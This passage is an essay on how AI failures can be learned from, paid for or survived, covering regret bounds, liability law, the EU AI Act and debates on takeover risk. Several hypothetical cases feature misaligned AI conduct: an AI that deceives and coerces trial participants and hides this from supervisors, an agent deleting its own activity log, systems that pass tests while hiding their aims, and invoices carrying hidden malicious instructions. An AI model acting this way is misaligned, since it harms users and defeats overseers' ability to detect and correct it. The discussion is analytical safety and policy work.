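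For AI agents, both assumptions seem partly right. A vendor can plant malicious instructions on a test web page and see whether its agent obeys them, without involving any customers. But OpenAI found out how badly its GPT-4o update flattered users only after releasing it widely. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could help people learn but could also increase the risk, and they suggest that trying the technology in a few sectors might be worthwhile. Gans's column similarly recommends more small-scale experiments while the damage can still be limited, and reforms to make AI adoption more reversible.

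This is close to Wildavsky's advice to take risks in small doses, so in practice the two views disagree mainly about failures that people already know how to reverse. In a later paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that the best way to regulate depends critically on the size of the potential harm relative to the technology's benefits.

### Mistakes that a learner can put behind it

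Economic models usually describe one big decision, whereas learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies learners that make the same kind of decision many times. Suppose an agent must choose one of ten methods to process each invoice. A bad choice can cost up to $100, and after each invoice the agent finds out what every method would have cost. Its regret is how much more it loses than it would have by always using the single best method.

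A standard algorithm called Hedge begins by giving every method the same weight. It then chooses among them at random according to their weights, and reduces the weight of those that do badly. If there are N options and T rounds, and no choice can cost more than L in one round, a well-tuned version of Hedge guarantees that its expected regret is at most:

L × √((T/2) × ln N)

For ten methods and 10,000 invoices, this comes to about $10,700, or $1.07 per invoice. For a million invoices, it is about $107,000, or 11 cents per invoice. The total keeps growing, but the average falls towards zero, so the agent eventually does almost as well as if it had known the best method from the start.

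If a bad choice could cost $10,000 instead of $100, all of these figures would be a hundred times larger. The average would still fall towards zero, so in this sense large mistakes don't prevent learning, but they can make it much slower. To guarantee an average regret of $1 per invoice, Hedge needs about 11,500 invoices when mistakes cost up to $100, but about 115 million when they cost up to $10,000. At 1,000 invoices a day, that would take about 12 days in the first case and 315 years in the second.

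The guarantee holds even if no loss is ever undone. If the agent wastes $100 on an invoice, the money can be lost for good as long as the agent can make a fresh choice on the next one. Learning theory therefore supports a condition weaker than restoration, namely that a mistake must not take away the learner's later choices. A permanent loss can meet this condition if the person who suffers it can afford to continue.

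A trap is a mistake the agent can't recover from. Suppose that one of the ten methods permanently corrupts the accounts, so that every later invoice costs an extra $1 whatever the agent does. The agent can't recognise this method before trying it, so there is a one in ten chance that it picks the trap for its first invoice. The expected loss is then at least 10 cents per invoice, and this average never falls. If the agent's first choice is safe, it can keep using that method forever, but then it will never find out whether another is better.

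A trap that costs $1 per invoice can be as bad as recoverable mistakes that cost a hundred times more:

| Number of invoices | Most that Hedge loses on average if mistakes cost up to $100 | Average loss from the $1 trap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,700 | $1,000 |
| 1 million | $107,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 million | $339,000 | $1 million |

The size of each mistake matters more over 10,000 invoices, but whether the agent can escape the trap matters more over ten million. The trap adds up to one very large failure, like the nightly damage to the bakery's customer records. A rule that no invoice may lose more than $5 would rule out all the $100 mistakes but not the trap.

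### Asking someone who knows where the traps are

Learners can sometimes get out of a trap with help. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained agents on control tasks where they could get stuck, such as when a robot arm pushes an object off the table and out of reach. The agents learned to predict and avoid situations they couldn't escape, and to ask a person to reset the task when they got stuck. To teach them this, a person had to identify the first moment in each run from which the agent couldn't recover. The agent couldn't recover from any later moment either, so the person could find the first one by repeatedly checking the midpoint of the remaining steps, which takes about 14 checks for a run of 10,000 steps.

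On the hardest object-handling tasks, the agents needed only about 100 resets in 3 million steps of training, up to fifteen times fewer than with earlier methods. But they learned which situations they couldn't escape partly by getting stuck in them, which was acceptable because a person could always put the object back on the table. If an agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, nobody can reverse the disclosure.

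In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use "catastrophe" for any irreparable harm, including fairly small harms such as a serious medical error or the crash of a robotic vehicle. An agent that learns only by trial and error can't reliably avoid such harm, because it can't tell whether an action is safe without trying it. Their agent can instead ask a mentor what to do.

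A falling error rate, the usual standard for learning, is too weak for this problem. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, but if each mistake carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of having avoided catastrophe has fallen from 37% to less than 0.01%. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero as the number of decisions grows. They also want the share of decisions on which the agent asks for help to approach zero, since otherwise the mentor might as well do the job.

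They make four main assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy and always answers. The agent can become almost as safe as the mentor, but the result doesn't promise that it will be safer.
- Similar situations call for similar actions. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a slightly different situation, the extra risk is at most proportional to the difference between the two.
- The agent never sees how much risk it took. It learns only from the mentor's answers.
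- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when catastrophe is impossible.

They prove that the task is impossible in general without the last assumption. In the worst case, any agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, such that an answer about one group reveals nothing about any other. The agent can't ask about most of the groups, so it must guess. Each wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but the agent makes so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

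With all four assumptions, both the extra risk and the share of decisions that need help approach zero. The algorithm that achieves this uses a version of Hedge to imitate the mentor and occasionally asks for help at random. It also asks whenever the situation is too different from those in which it has seen the mentor take the action it is considering. Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits the risk from each one.

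However, progress can be extremely slow. The guaranteed limit on requests for help depends on how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. If one number is enough, the agent must make about 64 times as many decisions to halve the share on which it may need help, ignoring some smaller terms. If it takes ten numbers, as for a bakery whose invoices differ in ten ways, the agent must make about 4.4 trillion times as many. Real agents may do much better than this worst-case limit, but the limit itself gives little reassurance in a case like the bakery's.

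The assumption about similar situations is also questionable when somebody is trying to deceive the agent. An invoice with hidden malicious instructions may look almost identical to a hundred safe ones. Plaut and colleagues need to assume only that some way of describing invoices places the malicious one far from the others, but in practice the agent needs a detector that can pick up the difference. If the detector misses it, the agent won't ask for help when it most needs to.

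An agent can also make a later catastrophe more likely without causing one now. Suppose it deletes the bakery chain's backups on Monday to save space, and then deletes the order records by mistake on Thursday. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor who faces the same situations, so on Thursday the mentor would have no backups either, and the comparison doesn't count the danger the agent created on Monday. They left open whether an agent can learn to do well with less and less help when it gets only one attempt and its actions permanently change the situations it will face.

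## The view that failures must be payable

People who think that failures must be payable argue that a failure can be both huge and permanent as long as whoever caused it pays for all of it. If a vendor's agent sends a customer's home address to a stranger, nobody can make the stranger forget it, but a court can order the vendor to pay. The vendor loses the same money whether or not anyone can undo the harm, so it has the same reason to prevent the next leak.

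The payment corrects behaviour because it takes money from the vendor, not because it compensates the victim. If a government fund compensated the victims without charging the vendor, the vendor would have no new reason to fix its agent. If the vendor instead paid a fine to the treasury, it would still want to avoid another leak, even though the victims would get nothing.

### How expected liability sets a vendor's precautions

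A vendor's expected liability is the chance that its product causes harm, multiplied by what the vendor would then have to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, uses this idea in an economic model of accidents. If x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss, society does best when the injurer chooses the x that minimises:

x + p(x) × L

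Under strict liability, injurers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. An injurer who can afford to pay, and who cares only about average costs, therefore weighs the cost of care against the full expected harm and takes as much care as society would want.

Suppose a vendor's agent handles customer records, and a leak would do $2 million of permanent harm. Without precautions, the chance of a leak is 5% a year, so the vendor's expected liability is $100,000 a year. A filter on outgoing messages costs $20,000 a year and cuts the chance to 2%, which reduces expected liability by $60,000. Adding staff to review unusual messages costs another $180,000 a year and cuts the chance to 1%, which reduces expected liability by only $20,000 more. The vendor buys the filter but doesn't hire the reviewers, which is also the best choice for society. The leak's permanence affects this calculation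 only through the size of the loss.

The calculation depends on victims suing and winning. If they trace only one leak in four to the vendor, its expected liability without precautions falls to $25,000. The filter then saves only $15,000, so the vendor buys nothing. Polinsky and Shavell have proposed raising damages to make up for the cases that escape liability. In this example, the vendor would pay $8 million for each leak traced to it. In Filan's interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, says that American courts haven't followed this advice.

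Courts must also put a price on harm that money can't repair, and they may set it too low. Death is the clearest case of a permanent loss. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, but Weil says damages for a death tend to be lower, largely because they leave out what the life was worth to the person who lost it. A vendor can therefore pay such an award in full without paying for all the harm.

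### When the vendor can't pay

Shavell calls injurers judgment-proof if they can't pay everything they legally owe. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid an accident that brings $100,000 of liability than one that brings $30,000, because either would take everything they have. In general, a firm with assets A treats any loss above A as if it were A.

Suppose the agent now handles so many records that a leak would do $100 million of harm, but the vendor has only $10 million. The vendor pays for any precautions out of its revenue.

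| Precautions | Yearly cost of precautions | Yearly chance of a leak | Average yearly cost to society | Average yearly cost to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 5% | $5 million | $500,000 |
| Filter | $20,000 | 2% | $2.02 million | $220,000 |
| Filter and reviewers | $200,000 | 1% | $1.2 million | $300,000 |

For society, the reviewers are now well worth their cost, but the vendor still won't hire them. Not hiring them saves the vendor $80,000 a year and costs society $820,000 on average. The vendor's column would be the same even if a leak would do $1 billion of harm. The vendor would hire the reviewers only if it had more than $18 million to lose, and a start-up with $500,000 wouldn't even buy the filter.

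Magnitude therefore matters on this view too, but only relative to what the vendor can pay. Recovery can reduce a loss to an amount the vendor can pay. If the failure were a deletion instead of a leak, and the vendor could restore 90% of the lost value at no cost, it would owe $10 million and could just about pay. Its interests would then match society's again.

A judgment-proof firm may also take on work that it should avoid altogether. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Likewise, the vendor in the table gains from selling its agent with only the filter if the agent earns more than $220,000 a year, even though doing so costs society about $2 million.

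The problem is milder if a vendor is liable only for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. If a court would expect both the filter and the reviewers, the vendor can avoid all liability by spending $200,000 a year on them. That is less than the $220,000 it would cost on average to buy only the filter and risk bankruptcy. A vendor with $5 million would still take the risk, because its average cost would be $120,000.

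Negligence works only if courts know which precautions to expect. Weil tells Filan that courts will find this difficult for advanced AI, because nobody knows how to make it reliably safe. Courts in negligence cases also rarely ask whether the defendant should have built the product at all. For example, they ask whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians.

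Governments could require vendors to hold enough assets to pay for the harm they might cause, but this would exclude some firms that ought to operate. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but causes only about $100,000 on average. A firm willing to pay $100,000 to run the plant might not have $2 million. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) describes the same drawback for rules that force firms to insure. Courts can also hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary, which gives the parent a reason to control the risk.

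### Weil's charge for near misses

The damage from some catastrophes would exceed any company's assets, and the worst would leave no courts to sue in. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation isn't feasible. He proposes collecting the money earlier, when an AI system causes an accident that its developer can pay for. If the accident suggests that the system could easily have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe that didn't happen.

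Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it uses deception and coercion and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million.

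The developer pays this only if a near miss happens and somebody sues. If equally risky systems ended up in court only one time in four, a developer would expect to pay about $500 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. The court would have to award $8 billion to bring the expected payment up to $2 billion, and many developers couldn't pay that. Weil accepts that a near miss must be likely to happen before a catastrophe does. He adds that developers need only expect to pay, so in the best case they would be so careful that no court ever had to award damages.

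The award would also depend on whether preventing the accident would have made a catastrophe less likely. It would be high if the developer could have protected the participants by training the system not to deceive people, because that training would probably have reduced the larger danger too. It would be much lower if the participants fell ill because the system misread a dose. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, a post by Weil, bases the estimate of risk on what a reasonable person would have believed at the time, given what the developer knew or should have known.

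### Objections to Weil's proposal

American law currently makes such damages hard to win. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the constitutional guarantee of due process makes them wary of awards that greatly exceed the harm. In the drug trial example, the punitive damages are 200 times the harm. Weil doesn't expect courts to drop the recklessness requirement on their own, but says that legislatures could, and that a statute might also give developers the fair warning that due process requires.

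Strict liability would need a smaller change. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that people who blast with dynamite are already strictly liable for the harm they cause because their work is abnormally dangerous. Courts could treat the development of some AI systems as abnormally dangerous too.

Trout objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that courts would estimate the risk of catastrophe inconsistently and without all the available information. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on such an estimate, and that a jury at least makes its own after seeing how the system failed. Juries can make large errors without much damage to the scheme, because developers respond to the average amount they expect to pay.

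This answers the objection if the errors are random, but a jury that has just heard from a hundred sick people might consistently overestimate the risk. Trout also suspects that developers would see good lawyers as a safer investment than safety research. Weil's point about averages doesn't address this concern, because better lawyers would lower the average.

Weil concedes more to the objection that near misses might never happen. A system might show no sign of danger until it caused a catastrophe, and the developer would then have had nothing to pay for beforehand. Developers might also prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the larger risk. Weil doesn't think there are strong reasons to expect either problem, but says that both might require other policies. His proposal therefore depends on how often small failures and large ones share a cause, which is unsettled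 and also matters for the view that failures must be small.

Developers who don't believe in catastrophic risk might ignore the threat of punitive damages. Weil would therefore make them buy insurance, so that a more cautious insurer has to agree to cover them. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could hurt the people whose rights it should protect by making insurance against injury too expensive.

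Weil also responds to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, who worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. He argues that it would discourage only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits, and that governments can subsidise research that benefits everyone. This is a good reply if governments can identify such research. If they can't, a developer that pays for all the harm it causes but earns only part of the benefit will be too cautious.

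Some harm is too indirect for liability to work. Suppose Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and its next system injures somebody. Weil says no court could plausibly hold Meta liable, and suggests governments may need to regulate the release of such models directly.

Trout instead proposes charging developers before anything goes wrong, through a fee paid to the government each time they train a powerful model. The fee would be based on a survey of experts' estimates of the risk. To encourage honesty, the government would reward answers that proved more common than the respondents had predicted.

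Such a fee doesn't depend on near misses, but it can encourage only precautions that change the experts' estimates. Trout notes that the United States charged nuclear operators according to the maximum power output of each plant, which gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen a plant's size. Even if the fees were accurate, no government could compensate anyone after human extinction.

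### Gans's ranking of liability above bans

Gans makes a more general case for liability in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*. His model has two competing technologies that may each prove harmful, and people can find out only by using them. Gans compares four policies: liability for actual harm, a tax on a technology known to be harmful, a ban on using it, and a ban on further research into it. Liability does at least as well as the tax, and the tax does at least as well as the ban on use. The research ban does worst, because people can keep using the harmful version.

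Liability can do better than the tax because it makes firms consider harm that nobody has confirmed yet. Suppose technology A has a benefit of 20 and is certain to do damage of 15, while technology B has a benefit of 10 and a 40% chance of doing the same damage. Gans assumes that a firm never pays more than the benefit it received, so a firm that uses B can owe at most 10.

| | Technology A | Technology B |
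|---|---|---|
| Average gain to society | 5 | 4 |
| Firm's average gain under the tax | 5 | 10 |
| Firm's average gain under liability | 5 | 6 |

A is better for society, but the tax falls only on A and makes B look twice as good. Liability nearly corrects this, and a firm that gains slightly more from A than the table shows will choose A. The remaining error comes from the limit on what the firm can pay, so this is another case of the judgment-proof problem.

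Gans's ranking depends on courts being able to observe the harm and take the entire benefit from both the users and the suppliers of a technology, which he admits is optimistic. He also assumes that the damage is moderate enough for a sufficiently advanced version of a harmful technology to be worth using. If the damage exceeds even that version's benefit, the case for bans becomes stronger. Firms in the model can also switch technologies freely in the second period, and Gans leaves irreversible choices for later research. The ranking therefore gives little support to relying on liability for failures that are enormous or permanent.

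### Irreparable harm and the EU's AI Act

Lawyers have long distinguished harm that money can make up for from harm that it can't, which they confusingly call "irreparable". A claimant must usually show a risk of irreparable harm before an American court will grant an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the US Supreme Court required claimants seeking a permanent injunction to show that remedies such as damages would be inadequate.

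Whether a harm is "irreparable" therefore depends mainly on whether money can compensate for it, not on whether it can be undone. If an agent loses a bakery $50,000 in orders, the bakery may never recover the orders, but a court can normally order payment for the loss. A leaked trade secret is more likely to count as irreparable, because it is hard to estimate what the secret would have been worth.

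Courts don't usually treat a large financial loss as irreparable unless it threatens to destroy the claimant's business. In *Doran v. Salem Inn* (1975), the Supreme Court accepted that possible bankruptcy was enough for a temporary injunction. American courts also make an exception if the party that owes the money is insolvent, as a federal appeals court explained in *Brenntag v. Bank of India* (1999). A court can then act before the harm happens instead of ordering a payment that will never be made. But an injunction takes time to get. It can't prevent a leak that takes two seconds, though it can stop a vendor from running a faulty agent for another month.

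The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, before the 2026 amendments, distinguishes the properties more explicitly. Article 7 lists what the European Commission must consider before it adds a use of AI to the high-risk category. One criterion is the potential extent of the harm, including its intensity and how many people it could affect. Another is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome. The Commission must treat any outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights as not easily reversible, even if there are technical means of reversing it.

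The Commission must also consider whether a person can override the system and whether existing EU law gives victims effective redress. Article 7 excludes claims for damages from this redress, so the Commission can't treat possible compensation as a reason to leave a dangerous use out of the high-risk category.

The Act's definition of a serious incident, in Article 3, requires irreversibility only for disruptions to critical infrastructure. Providers therefore needn't report a fully repaired blackout on that ground. Serious harm to health counts whether or not it is permanent, so a provider must report an injury that puts a patient in intensive care even if the patient recovers completely.

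## The view that the correcting system must survive

When a faulty product kills someone, the victim can't be compensated, but the product's maker and its regulators can still learn from the death. People who think the correcting system must survive judge a failure by whether those who would notice it, trace it and fix the product can still act. If they can, the failure can be learned from, even if it is huge, permanent and uncompensated.

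The vendor doesn't have to survive for the industry to learn from its failure. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has the best safety record and has done well commercially. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor think that poor safety contributed to both failures. Four companies are too few to establish this, and they acknowledge that it is not yet clear how much Tesla, another aggressive developer, will be hurt by its approach. If they are right, an industry can learn from failures that force the responsible firms out of the market.

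A small failure can hinder learning more than a large one. Suppose the bakery chain's agent pays a $300 invoice twice, then deletes its own activity log to free up disk space. Nobody can work out why it paid twice, so it may well do so again. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, gives a larger example. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it a software update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have fixed the mistake.

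The engineers could never correct that lander, but they could write better updates for later missions. Whether the correcting system has survived therefore depends on who is meant to learn. A bakery that closes learns nothing more, but its vendor may still learn from the failure. If the vendor closes too, its competitors may learn. In the extreme case, the failure leaves nobody at any level to learn from it.

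### Bostrom's case against trial and error

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described this case long before anyone sold AI agents. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they threaten and whether those people could recover. A risk is "endurable" if they could recover or find ways of coping, and "terminal" if it would kill them or cripple them for good. An existential risk is a terminal risk to humanity as a whole.

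Bostrom counts a world war with conventional weapons as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from it, but he doesn't think this makes it acceptable. The survival test needs the same qualification. People can use it to judge whether they could learn from a failure, but not whether the lesson would be worth the deaths.

People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and industrial disasters partly by living through them. Bostrom argues that this approach is unworkable for existential risks because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. For example, before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Setting off a bomb was not a safe way to find out, because if they were right, no one would have survived to record the result. Bostrom adds that markets may provide too little protection against such risks, because everyone benefits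 from it whether or not they paid for it.

The correcting system can be lost even if humanity survives. Some of the existential disasters Bostrom describes leave people alive but permanently thwart their potential. The survivors might know exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to change it.

This argument rules out learning from the catastrophe itself, but not from smaller failures beforehand. Bostrom notes that small meteor impacts help people estimate the chance of a large one, though he says most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent. Much of the later disagreement about AI is over whether it will produce smaller failures that give similar evidence about a catastrophe.

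### Yudkowsky and Soares on the first critical attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that it won't provide enough of them. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), says that developers must make an AI safe before it is powerful enough to kill them or resist correction, and that it must then stay safe afterwards. Their argument has roughly five premises:

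- Developers will eventually build an AI, or a group of AIs, that could kill everyone.
- If its aims conflict with human survival, it will use this power, and nobody will be left to try again.
- Developers can safely test their methods only on systems that lack this power.
- Conditions change so much once a system has it that methods that worked before may well fail.
- Nobody understands AI well enough to predict these failures and prevent them in advance.

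If the premises about power and testing are true, developers get only one attempt at the critical step, but that attempt won't necessarily fail. A bridge builder may also get only one attempt at a particular bridge, and most bridges stay up because they resemble earlier ones. The case for expecting failure therefore depends mostly on the premise that conditions change greatly and the claim that nobody can predict the effects.

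Yudkowsky supports this view with the loss of the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA launched in 1992. The probe went silent after 330 days in space, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, collected in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the relevant physics and could test equipment in a vacuum chamber, but it couldn't reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on Earth. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers face a larger change of conditions with much less understanding of what they have built.

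An AI system may also behave differently because it knows that conditions have changed. In their companion, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine testing whether a colleague is fit to be a country's dictator by making him the mock dictator of a town. He might behave well there because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. Developers could instead trick an AI into believing that it has a real chance to seize power. But an AI that falls for the trick is less capable than the one they are worried about, so the test doesn't show how the more capable AI would behave.

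These analogies show that good test results can mislead, but not how often they will. NASA builds most probes for a single mission, whereas AI developers train one system after another and can run each one millions of times. Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post similarly said that it shows the problem could be very hard but doesn't establish how much will carry over from weaker systems. Another pointed out that a faulty AI might not seek power. If it merely cheats on its tasks, people may still be around to correct it.

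According to Lawfare's review of the book, the danger depends on three open questions: how hard it is to give an AI the right aims, whether an AI with the wrong aims could really overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The third is the most relevant to learning, because it determines which failures people will have seen by then.

### Learning a lot and learning enough

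In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that developers must get the first critical attempt right, but he expects them to learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. He argues that developers train AI continuously as its abilities increase, so their methods don't have to survive one drastic jump from weak systems to strong ones. Training also favours systems that do impressive work over systems that hide what they can do, so people will have seen an AI do something slightly less impressive before one can design dangerous molecular machines. Christiano also thinks that researchers can study deception in advance, and that AI will speed up safety research before becoming catastrophically dangerous.

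Yudkowsky doesn't claim that people will learn nothing. He doubts that they will learn enough, and a simple calculation shows how both of them could be right. Suppose a developer's methods start with k faults, each of which would be fatal in an AI that could overpower people. Each fault shows up in weaker systems with probability r, independently of the others, and the developer fixes every fault that shows up. The chance that at least one fatal fault remains is then:

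1 − r^k

| Number of fatal faults at the start | Half show up early | 90% show up early | 99% show up early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 3% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 10% |

A developer who starts with ten faults and can expect to find nine will learn a great deal, but still has a 65% chance of disaster. Nobody knows the real values of k and r. The calculation also assumes that every repair works, but a repair might only teach the AI not to show the fault during tests.

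Gradual progress helps only if people can notice a fault and repair it in the time they have left. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* quotes a comment that contrasts the stage at which people can learn from failures with the stage at which "failure kills the observer", and argues that methods must work in both even if the move between them is gradual. Yudkowsky uses the example of the Maginot Line, the fortifications France began building in 1929. German forces came through the Ardennes in 1940 one battalion after another, but France could not build a better line between the first battalion and the next.

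Christiano also concedes that he expects companies to be able to build valuable AI products without solving the underlying safety problem, so they won't have to solve it until it is too late. This matters for market correction because a vendor won't lose customers over an agent that does good work while hiding its aims. Researchers might still find the fault by looking for it, but no commercial loss would push the vendor to pay for the search. Christiano thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

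Getting the first attempt right may not be enough. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that developers would then have to succeed with the next powerful system, and the one after that. Suppose the first system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and each system's risk is independent. If the nth system's risk is 10% divided by n, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 41% after a hundred systems and approaches certainty as more are built. If the nth system's risk is 10% divided by n², that chance never exceeds 16%. Learning must therefore reduce the risk quickly as well as steadily, much as an agent that might fall into a trap must limit its total risk and not just its error rate.

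### Gradual adoption and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, doubt that people will give an AI so much power. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because safety limited how far each round of road testing could go beyond the last. A system must perform reliably when less is at stake before an organisation lets it make important decisions. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it.

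This is a good argument about faults that show up early, but a deceptive system might pass the early tests because they are early. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem but not a reason to expect disaster. They say that developers can detect deception by examining a system's internals and using other AI, and that security measures outside the system add protection. How well this works depends on whether detection improves as fast as deception does.

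One of their own examples shows how a fault can escape testing without any deception. Epic, a medical software company, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which can't help warn a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the problem. Testers missed this, but hospitals and researchers could still discover it afterwards because the failure left them able to compare the predictions with what happened to patients.

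Slow adoption doesn't guarantee that anyone will trace harm to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport, where people can usually connect a crash to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm the recommendation algorithms have done. They conclude that market forces were arguably too weak to make social media serve society. They exclude military AI from their analysis, although it could threaten the correcting system more directly than a shopping robot could.

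Narayanan and Kapoor's main policy for catastrophic risks is to build resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. This can protect the correcting system even when no one knows what will damage it. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they discuss ways to improve resilience without drastic restrictions, but acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in it. That reluctance weakens the case for relying on resilience, as does the possibility that adoption will speed up. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their original essay, objects that effects that are gradual at first may not stay gradual.

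### What each side must show

Both sides agree that people can learn something from the failures of weaker systems. To show that this won't be enough, Yudkowsky and Soares need to identify a kind of fatal fault that stays hidden until an AI can overpower people, or one whose repair works only until then. To justify the title of their book, they must also show that such a fault is very likely.

Critics of this view need more than examples of early failures that somebody fixed. They must give reasons to expect that nearly every fatal kind of fault has an early version, and that people will find and remove its cause in time. Narayanan and Kapoor could instead show that no AI will get enough power for the fault to be fatal. It would then matter much less whether early failures resemble late ones, but showing this requires predicting how people will use AI as well as what AI can do.

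Researchers could get some evidence by fixing a fault in one AI system and checking whether the same method works in more capable ones. Repeated failures as the systems became more capable would support Yudkowsky and Soares, and continued success would support Christiano, though every result would come from a system that couldn't overpower anyone.

### Many reversible steps that nobody can reverse together

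People could also lose the ability to correct AI without any single disaster. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable superintelligence, from accumulative ones. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Kasirzadeh's description of accumulative risks as "a gradual accumulation of critical AI-induced threats", including severe vulnerabilities and the erosion of economic and political structures.

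*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose some of their influence over economies and governments without a hostile AI or a coordinated takeover. These institutions serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation, and they would need people less if AI replaced them in these roles.

For example, 1,000 bakeries in a region might each employ a clerk to order supplies, then replace the clerks with AI agents, one bakery at a time. At first, any bakery that regrets this can rehire a clerk within a week. But spare clerks cost money, so competition pushes bakeries to let them go. The clerks take other jobs and nobody trains new ones, until only 50 people in the region still know the work. Any one bakery can still hire one of them, but if a bad update disables every agent at once, at least 950 bakeries won't find a clerk to hire.

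Suppliers then close their telephone lines because almost all orders come from agents, so even a bakery with a clerk has nowhere to send a manual order. Agents soon place more orders than anyone can read. The bakeries use other agents to check them, and no person can notice a slow rise in errors. The bakeries have lost much of their ability to notice a failure, as well as their ability to switch back.

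The same process could make it harder to correct failures through politics. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to workers who want those companies to change. The workers may still vote, but they can't put pressure on anyone by striking if nobody needs their work. Even if they all know what has gone wrong, they might have little power to fix it.

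Dependence also affects whether a technology is worth adopting. Acemoglu and Lensman's model treats the chance of being unable to switch back as fixed, but with dependence it rises as more people adopt. If the damage is 30 times output, as in the earlier example, adoption could be worthwhile for a sector while this chance is 1% but no longer worthwhile by the time it reaches 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider accumulative risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Their example of electricity suggests one reason, which is that people can still correct a technology they depend on completely. Factories gained little from electric power for decades, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. A redesigned factory can't easily return to steam, but its owners can replace a dangerous motor, and governments can change the safety rules.

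Kulveit and colleagues could reply that electricity didn't replace the engineers and inspectors, but AI might. Their argument therefore requires people to hand over supervision as well as ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human jobs. But somebody has to pay for that control. If one of 1,000 bakeries keeps a clerk who could train others in an emergency, all of them benefit but only one pays the wages, so each has a reason to leave the expense to another.

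## Deleted data and misdirected money

An agent that orders a bakery's supplies also deletes old records and pays invoices. Both actions can be hard to undo even when there is a record of the earlier state, such as a backup of the data or a bank's ledger of payments. Recovering the data depends mostly on where people keep the backups and who can access them, and recovering the money depends mostly on the payment system's rules.

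### What decides whether deleted data comes back

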